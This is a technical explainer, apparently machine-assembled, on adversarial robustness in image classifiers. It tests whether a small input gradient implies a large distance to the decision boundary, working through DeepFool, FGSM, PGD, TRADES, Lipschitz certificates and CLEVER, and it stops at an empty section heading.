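# Input gradients, margins and boundary curvature: when a small gradient means an input is hard to attack

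## Background: decision boundaries, margins and input gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the label names the kind of object in the picture. Neural networks classify ordinary images accurately, but a change too small for a person to notice can often alter the label. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reports that such a change exists for virtually any image that a standard network classifies correctly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

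Some images need a larger change than others before the classifier's label flips, and it would be useful to identify them with little computation. One possible indicator is the input gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes as the input changes. The usual argument is that a small gradient means the output changes slowly, so the nearest point with a different label must be far away. Much of the trouble with this argument comes from confusing several quantities that have similar names.

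### Scores, probabilities and loss

The last layer of the network outputs one real number per class. These numbers are the scores, or logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log p_y for an input whose correct class is y. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. Softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. If the correct class had a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

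The score gap is the correct class's score minus a rival's. In the example it is 2 against the second class and 3 against the third, and the label stays correct as long as every gap is positive. Adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the gaps or the probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases the gaps to 20 and 30, raises the correct class's probability above 0.99999999, and reduces the loss almost to zero. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the rescaled network still gives every input the same label.

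### The decision boundary and the distance to it

Input space has one dimension for each number in the input, and a classifier divides it into regions, each with a label. The decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. Between two classes, it consists of the points where the gap between their scores is zero and no other class scores higher. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes the boundary of a smooth many-class network as a union of surfaces, one for each pair of classes whose regions touch, and each surface has one dimension fewer than the input space.

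The input margin is the distance in input space from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*). It is a length in units of pixel value, whereas the score gap is a difference between two outputs. The rescaled network above has score gaps ten times larger but the same margins, because its boundary has not moved. Within one network, two images can also have the same score gap and very different margins, if the gap shrinks much faster near one image than near the other.

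The score gap is still an attractive substitute for the margin because it takes only one pass through the network, while computing the exact margin of a deep network is intractable in general. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this substitute on networks trained to resist attack, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. For each test image, they ran an algorithm that looks for the closest point across the boundary. They then compared how the images ranked by that distance and by the gap between the two highest scores. The correlation was strong for most of the models, reaching 0.86, but weak for two of the CIFAR-10 models. So in many robust networks the score gap ranks images roughly by margin, but this isn't guaranteed, and the ranking doesn't give the distances themselves.

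### Epsilon-balls and norms

The distance between two inputs depends on the norm, the rule used to measure the size of a change. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The epsilon-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of it. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square.

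CIFAR-10, for example, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as one of 256 brightness levels. Researchers usually scale these to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The most common test uses the l-infinity norm with epsilon = 8/255, which allows all 3,072 numbers to change at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction, or about 3% of the full range.

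If all 3,072 colour values change by 8/255, the l2 length of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. A common l2 setting on the same images is epsilon = 0.5. A change of that length can move a single colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two levels each. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both as part of the specification of robustness.

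Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m, and each input moves by epsilon in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by epsilon times m times n. For a CIFAR-10 image with epsilon at 8/255, the rise is about 96m, though no pixel value changes by more than 0.032. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why networks can withstand a good deal of noise and still have adversarial examples close to their inputs.

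### Gradients with respect to inputs and weights

The loss depends on the weights and on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The weight gradient measures how the loss would change with each weight if the image stayed fixed. Training uses it to reduce the loss. The input gradient measures how the loss, or a score, would change with each pixel value if the weights stayed fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 entries regardless of the network's size. Here, "gradient" alone means the input gradient.

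There are two versions of it. The score gradient is the gradient of the score gap, and the loss gradient is the gradient of the training loss. With only two classes, the formula that Croce and Hein give for the cross-entropy loss reduces to

loss gradient = −(1 − p_y) × score gradient

With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a sum of such terms, each of which is the gradient of the score gap against one rival class multiplied by that rival's probability. The loss gradient can therefore be small either because the scores hardly respond to the input or because the network is already confident. The shrinking caused by confidence is called saturation. In the two-class case, the loss gradient is about a sixth of the score gradient at p_y = 0.84 and a ten-thousandth of it at p_y = 0.9999.

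A gradient also describes only a single point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures score curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Boundary curvature instead describes how much the decision boundary bends as a surface in input space. For example, if a score gap depends on only one pixel value, it can rise and fall arbitrarily sharply along that axis while its boundary still consists of flat sheets.

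### Attacks and defences

An attack is an algorithm that looks for an adversarial example inside a given epsilon-ball. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

x + epsilon × sign(loss gradient at x)

Each pixel value moves by the full epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that, to a first approximation, this raises the loss by epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

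Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its adversarial accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack and epsilon, was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, both at epsilon = 8/255. Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that are safe at that epsilon, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists.

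Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this error by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximise different losses. The third searches for the nearest boundary point, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Square Attack was included partly because of gradient masking, in which small or uninformative gradients make gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples remain nearby. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then adopted it for a public ranking of robust models.

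The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as a minimum over a maximum. For each batch of images, PGD uses the input gradient to find perturbations that raise the loss, and the training step then uses the weight gradient to lower the loss on the perturbed images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces a variant called TRADES. It divides the errors under attack into inputs that the network already misclassifies and inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within epsilon of the boundary. The share of inputs in the second group is the boundary error. TRADES therefore minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean image and for a perturbed copy. The weight on the penalty sets the trade-off between clean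 accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 49.1% to 56.6% and clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.9%.

Adversarial training appears to move the decision boundary further from natural images. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked average margins during training and found them larger than in an ordinarily trained network, including in the l2 norm, although the training used l-infinity perturbations.

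The problem is far from solved even at this scale. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models that have 82–94% accuracy on clean images but only 27–64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. However, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors recognise nearly all the images that AutoAttack produces at that size.

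### The claim under examination

In October 2025 Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, put the case for small gradients in a form that one can test. They score each training image by its average input gradient norm (AIGN), which is the l2 norm of its loss gradient averaged over the N epochs (full passes through the data) of training:

AIGN(x) = (1/N) × [‖loss gradient at x in epoch 1‖ + … + ‖loss gradient at x in epoch N‖]

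They call images with low AIGN easy, and write that easy samples "are less vulnerable and occupy regions further from the decision boundary". They say hard samples often lie near strongly curved parts of the boundary. Their method, EasyCore, applies this idea by training a network on only the easy samples.

The claim combines three assertions: images with a low AIGN have large input margins, the boundary bends less near them than near hard images, and attacks of a given size succeed less often on them. The first and third are nearly equivalent, because a correctly classified image has an adversarial example within epsilon when its margin, measured in the same norm, is smaller than epsilon. The second is a separate matter, because a boundary of any shape can be close to an image or far from it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that how easily an attack succeeds on a sample depends on the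 boundary's distance, not its shape.

What AIGN measures also differs considerably from what the claim says about it. AIGN averages over all the networks that existed during training, while a margin belongs to one finished network, and Ramesh and colleagues compute the score on a single model and reuse it for others. AIGN is also based on the loss gradient, so confidence alone can lower it. Finally, whether an image is "less vulnerable" depends on the size of the attack. Ramesh and colleagues set epsilon to 8/2550, less than one brightness level, for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks and to 8/255 for networks trained with TRADES. An image can withstand every change of the smaller size and still have an adversarial example well inside the larger ball.

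## The basic argument: distance as score gap divided by gradient

The argument starts from a classifier so simple that the distance to its boundary has an exact formula. It has two classes, and its score gap, written F, is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

F(x) = w·x + b = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + b

The boundary is the set of points where F = 0. In two dimensions it is a straight line, and in n dimensions it is a hyperplane, a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions. The score gradient ∇F is the list of weights w, and it is the same at every input.

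### The distance to a linear boundary

Adding a perturbation r to the input changes F by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −F(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·r is at most ‖w‖ × ‖r‖, with equality only when r points along w or directly against it. No perturbation shorter than |F(x)| / ‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length does so if it points the right way:

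distance = |F(x)| / ‖w‖

shortest perturbation = −F(x) w / ‖w‖²

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states both as a lemma. The numerator is how much the score gap has to fall, and the denominator is how much it falls per unit of distance in the steepest direction. If w = (3, 4) and F(x) = 20, then ‖w‖ = 5, the distance is 4, and the shortest perturbation is (−2.4, −3.2).

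This is the distance in the l2 norm. For another norm, the denominator is the dual norm of w. The dual of the l_p norm is the l_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l2 is its own dual, and the dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute values. In the example, the l-infinity distance is 20 / (3 + 4), or about 2.86. The l-infinity attack reaches the boundary by lowering both inputs by 2.86, whereas the l2 attack lowers the more heavily weighted input more than the other.

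The choice of norm matters for AIGN, which uses the l2 norm of the gradient, while the most common attacks use l-infinity. For a gradient with 3,072 entries, the l1 norm can range from equal to the l2 norm, when only one entry is nonzero, to about 55 times the l2 norm, when all entries have the same magnitude. Two images with the same score gap and the same l2 gradient norm could therefore differ 55-fold in their l-infinity distance. The real spread is probably much smaller, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average l1 and l2 norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional across CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. However, these were averages over many images, and single images may vary more.

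With more than two classes, each rival class has its own score gap and score gradient, and the distance to the boundary is the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest score. For example, if the scores are 4, 2 and 1, the gaps are 2 and 3. If the corresponding score gradients have norms of 1 and 3, the distances are 2 and 1, so the lowest-scoring class is the easiest to reach.

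### One step of DeepFool

In a neural network the score gradient changes from point to point. The formula still gives an estimate if a straight-line approximation replaces the score gap near x:

F(x + r) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·r

This approximation has a linear boundary, and the distance to it is the linearised distance:

linearised distance = |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, give the many-class version, which takes the minimum over rival classes. They also show that this minimum is at least the smallest score gap divided by √2‖J‖_F, where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of all the scores. So if all the derivatives are small and the gaps are not, the linearised distance is large. This bound applies only to the linearised estimate, and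 the actual input margin can be smaller.

The DeepFool attack, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced to measure margins, applies the formula repeatedly. It computes the score gaps and score gradients at the current point, picks the rival class with the smallest ratio, and moves straight to the linearised boundary. It repeats this from each new point until the label changes. The length of the first step is the linearised distance.

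A one-dimensional example shows why the later steps are needed. Let F(x) = x² − 1, with the input at x = 3 and the boundary at x = 1, so the true distance is 2. At x = 3 the gap is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives a linearised distance of 1.33. The first step ends at 1.67, well short of the boundary. The next two steps, of 0.53 and 0.13, reach about 1.008. This is Newton's method for finding a root, and here it approaches the boundary without ever crossing it. DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to get across the boundary in such cases.

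On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the l2 length of the image. A much slower optimisation method averaged 2.4%, while FGSM, scaled up until it fooled 90% of the images, needed 12%. On GoogLeNet, a large network for the ImageNet photographs, the DeepFool average was 0.19%. The small number of steps suggests that the straight-line approximation was fairly good over these short distances. But the first step alone may not give the right distance, and DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point.

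Whether a single step falls short or goes too far depends on the score's curvature along the step. If the score gap shrinks more and more slowly on the way to the boundary, as in the example, the step is too short. If it shrinks faster and faster, the step crosses the boundary. Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, tested this in a different setting, where a model has rejected a person and the step is advice on how to change their data to be accepted. Across 80 small models, the share of rejected people whose step ended on the accepted side correlated at 0.985 with the share whose curvature had the favourable sign. That sign can't be determined from the value and gradient at x, because two scores can have the same value and gradient there but curve in opposite directions.

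### From the score gradient to the loss gradient

AIGN uses the loss gradient, while the distance formula contains the score gradient. With two classes, the first is the second multiplied by −(1 − p_y), the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to F. The sigmoid function σ gives the probability p_y:

p_y = σ(F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−F))

Since 1 − σ(F) = σ(−F),

‖loss gradient‖ = σ(−F) × ‖∇F‖

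The first factor depends only on the score gap. It is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.27 at F = 1, 0.018 at F = 4 and 0.0003 at F = 8. Once the gap exceeds about 3, each further unit divides the factor by roughly 2.7.

The claim that small gradients mean distant boundaries is partly right. A larger score gap and a smaller score gradient both reduce the loss gradient. Either change also increases the linearised distance, which is the gap divided by the size of the score gradient, if the other quantity stays fixed.

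Trouble arises when the gap and the score gradient grow together. Substituting the factorisation into the distance formula gives, for a correctly classified input,

linearised distance = F σ(−F) / ‖loss gradient‖

The numerator F σ(−F) peaks at about 0.28 near F = 1.3 and then falls towards zero, so the linearised distance is at most 0.28 divided by the loss-gradient norm. For a correctly classified input with a loss-gradient norm of 0.5, that bound is 0.56. For a norm of 0.005 it is 56, but the linearised distance can be far smaller. In the two-class case, a large loss gradient therefore guarantees a short linearised distance, but a small loss gradient alone doesn't show that the distance is long.

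The many-class version, with one term per rival, is

loss gradient = −[sum over rivals k of p_k × ∇(z_y − z_k)]

where z_y is the score of the correct class y. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the norm is at most 1 − p_y times the largest score-gradient norm. If one rival has nearly all of the remaining probability, the formula is close to the two-class one.

If two rivals share the remaining probability, their terms in the loss gradient can cancel. Suppose the correct class has a constant score of 2, and two rivals have scores of 5t and −5t, where t is a single input value. At t = 0 each rival has a probability of about 0.11, and their terms are equal and opposite, so the loss gradient is exactly zero. But moving t by 0.4 in either direction raises one rival's score to 2, which ties it with the correct class. The network is only 79% confident at t = 0 and all its scores are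 linear, so the zero gradient isn't caused by extreme confidence or curvature.

### Three inputs

The table shows the two-class formulas applied to three correctly classified inputs. The score is linear around each input, so the linearised distance is exact.

| Input | Score gap F | Score gradient ‖∇F‖ | Distance | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.036 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
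| C | 8 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

A and B fit the claim. They have the same score gradient, and A, which has the larger gap, has both the smaller loss gradient and the more distant boundary. C has the smallest loss gradient of the three but is four times nearer the boundary than A, because its gap is twice as large and its score falls eight times as fast. B and C are equally far from the boundary, although their loss gradients differ by a factor of 100. An l2 attack with epsilon = 1 would change the labels of B and C but not A, while a ranking by loss gradient would list C as the safest.

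Misclassified inputs can also be counterexamples to the claim, because they can have a large loss gradient while being far from the boundary. If F = −8 and ‖∇F‖ = 2, the factor σ(−F) is almost 1 and the loss gradient is 2.0, the largest so far. Yet the boundary is 4 units away, further than for any input in the table, because the input lies deep inside the region of the wrong class. This matters in practice for AIGN, since Ramesh and colleagues list mislabelling among the reasons a sample can be hard. A network that confidently gives a mislabelled image its true class will produce a large loss gradient there in every epoch, even if the boundary is far away.

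### First-order vulnerability

A second line of argument skips the boundary and asks how much an attack can raise the loss. The first-order estimate for FGSM is one case of a formula that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive for any norm:

rise in loss ≈ epsilon × ‖loss gradient‖ in the dual norm

The reasoning is the same as for the linear boundary, with the loss in place of the score gap. The rise in loss under attack is called adversarial damage. It is distinct from adversarial vulnerability, which is the probability that some perturbation within epsilon changes the label.

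With an l2 attack of epsilon = 0.5, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.018 at input A, 0.27 at B and 0.003 at C. The true rises are 0.030, 0.38 and 0.69. The prediction at C is too small by a factor of about 260, even though the score is exactly linear, because the cross-entropy loss is almost flat at F = 8 but steep by the time the gap has fallen to zero.

The approximation worked much better when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it to compare whole networks. They trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training at various strengths. For each network, they measured the average loss-gradient norm and the share of images whose label PGD could change by moving pixel values by up to 0.5% of their range. For most training methods, the results fell close to a single curve, with vulnerability rising as the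 average gradient norm increased. Other attacks, including DeepFool, gave the same pattern. This is good evidence that gradients matter, but it compares networks, while the claim about easy and hard samples compares images within one network. The average gradient norm can closely track vulnerability across networks even if gradient size incorrectly ranks many images within a network by how hard they are to attack.

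### The effect of input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also derived how vulnerability depends on the number of input values, d. Standard initialisation gives smaller weights to larger layers. For a single neuron connected to all d inputs, the typical weight is about 1/√d, so the total change grows as d × 1/√d = √d. Without this shrinking of the weights, Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up suggests growth in proportion to d.

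Their theorem extends this to deep networks. The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random and uncorrelated, the cross terms in the squared derivative average to zero, leaving only the squared products. The growing number of paths exactly offsets the shrinking weights, so the expected squared derivative is 1/d whatever the architecture. The l2 norm of the gradient therefore stays the same as d grows, while the l1 norm, which sets the effect of an l-infinity attack, grows as √d. An l2 attack gains just as much if its epsilon grows as √d, which keeps the change per pixel constant.

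The proof assumes a layered network of linear connections and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Each ReLU must block half of its inputs independently of the weights. The weights must have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and they must be uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers. For the l1 result, every pixel must also connect to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the edges of the image. The theorem does not cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and its assumptions about the weights no longer hold once training begins.

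To test whether the result holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, at high strength, removed it with some loss of accuracy. On the training images, however, the gradients shrank as training went on and stopped depending on d. AIGN is a score for training images, so a low value may partly reflect how well the network has fitted that particular image, which is weak evidence of how it responds to similar images it has not seen.

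*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses the distance formula to prove a related result for random convolutional networks with two classes. It shows that three facts hold with high probability: the score gap at the input is at most some constant a, the score gradient there has a norm of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving along the gradient then lowers the gap by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance. Over a distance of 2a/C the gap falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label must change. The paper also shows that a single gradient step is enough. For a typical image, the step is about 1/√d of the image's length. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and limits on the layers' widths, and it does not cover trained networks. For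 the networks it covers, it proves that the gradient stays nearly constant all the way to the boundary, which the basic argument assumes.

### What the argument assumes

Inferring a large input margin from a small loss gradient, and then the full claim about easy samples, requires four premises.

The linearised distance can be too large or too small unless the score is nearly linear between the input and the boundary. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the Jacobian norm of an ordinarily trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found an average of 0.14 at the original images and 0.19 at the images DeepFool had perturbed. This increase of about a third is modest, but it means that the scores change faster near the boundary than at the original images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that loss gradients at test images were on average only half as large as those at nearby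 points. Part of that difference would appear even with a linear score, because the factor σ(−F) in the loss gradient grows as the score gap closes.

Score gradients must also be of similar size across samples. The theoretical model in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition because it has a single linear score with ‖w‖ = 1. It defines a hard example as one closer to the boundary. In such a model the score gap equals the distance and the loss gradient with respect to the input has size σ(−distance), so the claim is true. (Their own theorem concerns the weight gradient, which also depends on the size of the input.) In real networks, score gradients can vary somewhat without changing which inputs are farther from the boundary. An input with twice the score gap of another is still farther away if its score gradient is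 less than twice as large. A and C fail this test because their score gaps differ by a factor of 2 and their score gradients by a factor of 8. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the score gap ranks all inputs in the same order as the input margin. They found strong correlations in most adversarially trained networks, which suggests that score gradients there don't vary enough to change the order much. Their two exceptions show that adversarial training doesn't ensure this, and ordinarily trained networks are a separate question.

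A third premise is that small loss gradients don't come from scaling or saturation alone. Rescaling the scores can shrink the loss gradient to almost nothing without moving the boundary. There is some evidence that saturation and distance go together in practice. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that, after very long training, points not close to the boundary were increasingly likely to have vanishingly small loss gradients, many of which the computer rounded to zero. This supports the claim as a rough tendency, but gradients rounded to zero can't be used to rank those points by distance from the boundary.

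Finally, the derivation doesn't support the claim by Ramesh and colleagues that low-gradient samples face flat parts of the boundary. It assumes a flat boundary and computes the distance to it, so it can't show which samples have flat boundaries near them. A score gap that is linear throughout a region does have a flat boundary there, but a small gradient at one point doesn't make the score gap linear. Ramesh and colleagues support this part of their claim with a two-dimensional example of 1,200 points, in which a network trained on only the 720 easiest points had a simpler boundary than one trained on them all. The example shows that hard points can make a network bend its boundary, but it doesn't measure how much the boundary bends in the part each easy point faces.

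## From one point to a whole ball: what gradient and curvature bounds guarantee

The linearised distance is exact when the score gap has the same gradient all the way from the input to the boundary. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and comparing attacks gives some idea of how much. If each score gap had a constant gradient throughout the epsilon-ball, one FGSM step would do about as much harm as a longer attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with epsilon = 4/255. The ordinarily trained network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM, but only 0.2% under twenty steps of PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

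The ordinary network is therefore far from linear over a ball of this size, while the fine-tuned one is roughly linear. This is consistent with DeepFool needing only a few steps on ordinary networks, because DeepFool recomputes the gradient at each step.

The gradient at the input doesn't show how far from the input the linear approximation is accurate. Suppose the score gap depends on one input value t as F(t) = 1 − t²/s². At t = 0, the gap is 1 and the gradient is 0 for every s. The linearised distance is therefore infinite, but the boundary is at distance s, which could be 1 or 0.001. To guarantee any distance, we need a bound on the gradient throughout the ball or on how fast the gradient can change.

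### The largest gradient in the ball

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee of the first kind. Let F be the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's. Along the straight path from x to x + δ, the small changes in F add up to an integral:

F(x + δ) = F(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇F(x + tδ)·δ dt

Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms, says that the size of ∇F·δ is at most ‖∇F‖ × ‖δ‖, with the gradient measured in the dual norm. If the perturbation brings F to zero, its length therefore satisfies

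‖δ‖ ≥ F(x) / (average of ‖∇F‖ along the path)

The path that an attack will take is unknown, so Hein and Andriushchenko replace the average with the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. That covers only perturbations that stay inside the ball, so the guarantee can't exceed R:

input margin ≥ min{ F(x) / (largest ‖∇F‖ in the ball), R }

With several rival classes, the guarantee uses the smallest of their ratios. Every choice of R gives a valid guarantee, so one can pick the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance. A larger ball raises the cap but may also include steeper regions.

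In the earlier example F(x) = x² − 1, the gap at x = 3 is 8 and the slope is 6. Within distance R, the steepest slope is 6 + 2R, at the end of the interval farther from the boundary. The best choice is R = 1, where 8 / (6 + 2R) is also 1, so the guaranteed distance is 1. The linearised distance is 1.33 and the true distance is 2. The average slope on the way to the boundary is 4, and 8 / 4 gives the true distance. The guaranteed distance is half the true distance because it uses the steepest slope in the whole ball, including parts that the shortest path to the boundary never crosses.

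For linear scores the gradient is the same everywhere and the guarantee is exact, provided R is large enough. For any other score, the gradient at x is only one of the values over which the formula takes the maximum. The maximum is at least as large as the value at x, so a large gradient there forces the guarantee down. But a small gradient at x isn't enough for a guarantee, because the gradient may be larger elsewhere in the ball.

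This problem may be common in well-trained classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. An input in one of these regions has a tiny gradient whether the nearest transition is close or far away. The maximum over the ball distinguishes these cases because it depends on whether the ball reaches the transition.

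Computing the maximum is the hard part. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on it for kernel methods (classifiers that compare an input with stored training points) and for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. Their technique extends to deeper networks in principle, but the amount of computation grows quickly because the technique treats almost every path through the network separately.

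### Using a known Lipschitz constant

A simpler but cruder approach uses one limit for all of input space. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of distance between two inputs. For a differentiable score gap, this is the largest gradient norm anywhere. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the guarantee for a network whose whole list of scores has a known constant L. In the l2 norm it is

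input margin ≥ score gap / (√2 × L)

where the score gap is the one between the two highest scores. The factor √2 allows for the predicted class's score falling while the rival's rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts guarantees of this type with adversarial training, which provides none. Once L is known, the guarantee takes a single pass through the network and doesn't use the input gradient at all.

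Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives a simple bound on L. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) refines this for a specific pair of classes by replacing the last layer's factor with the norm of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final weight matrix. The bound is still looser than necessary for most networks, since it allows for one perturbation being stretched by the maximum amount in every layer. Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds on the gradient were up to eight times smaller than the corresponding global ones, which makes the guaranteed distances up to eight times longer.

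Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to avoid this problem, in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Such a network may have much smaller score gaps than an ordinary one and still be safe over a longer distance, because its gaps can't close quickly. They write that a large score gap gives no information about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Standard attention layers, which are central to the transformer networks used for language, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

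Their analysis also shows that in a two-class network whose score gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap is never larger than the l2 distance to the boundary. In the ideal case, the gap is smooth and its gradient has norm exactly 1 near the boundary, which makes the gap equal to the distance there. The gradient then has the same size at all these inputs, so only the gap indicates their distance from the boundary. Where the gradient's norm is smaller than 1, the gap can grow more slowly than the distance. An input may then be farther from the boundary than the gap guarantees, but the gradient's size isn't enough to work out how much farther.

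### How CLEVER estimates the maximum

For large networks, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates the largest gradient in the ball by sampling. Its score, CLEVER, is meant to approximate Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee for any network, including those with ReLU units.

For one image and one rival class, CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from the ball and computes the norm of the score gradient at each. It does this for 500 batches, 512,000 gradients in all, and keeps the largest norm from each batch. The largest of these is probably still below the true maximum, so CLEVER extrapolates. Extreme value theory shows that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distributions, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the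 500 batch maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of the largest gradient norm. The CLEVER score is the score gap divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball. For an attack that may aim at any class, the CLEVER score is the smallest one over all rivals.

The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the batch maxima well for nearly all images. The resulting scores were usually smaller than the perturbations found by attacks, as a lower bound should be. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average score for untargeted attacks was 0.072 in the l2 norm, while Carlini and Wagner's strong optimisation attack found perturbations averaging 0.195.

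But CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and the estimate can be too high. A valid lower bound can never exceed the length of a successful perturbation. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the CLEVER score exceeded the length of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for 15–25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues report that these differences were fairly small. The differences were larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer when the attack aimed at the second most likely class. The average CLEVER score there was 0.60, while the average length of a successful perturbation was 0.26.

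The geometry of the sampling may explain part of this. Weng and colleagues draw points uniformly from an l2 ball of radius 5. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the ball's volume lies near its surface, so the chance that a random point falls within 4.95 of the image is about 4 in 100 trillion. The gradients are therefore sampled much further from the image than the adversarial examples are, and all 512,000 samples can miss a narrow steep region near the image. The same weakness makes the method vulnerable to gradient masking.

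### How a Hessian bound links the point to the ball

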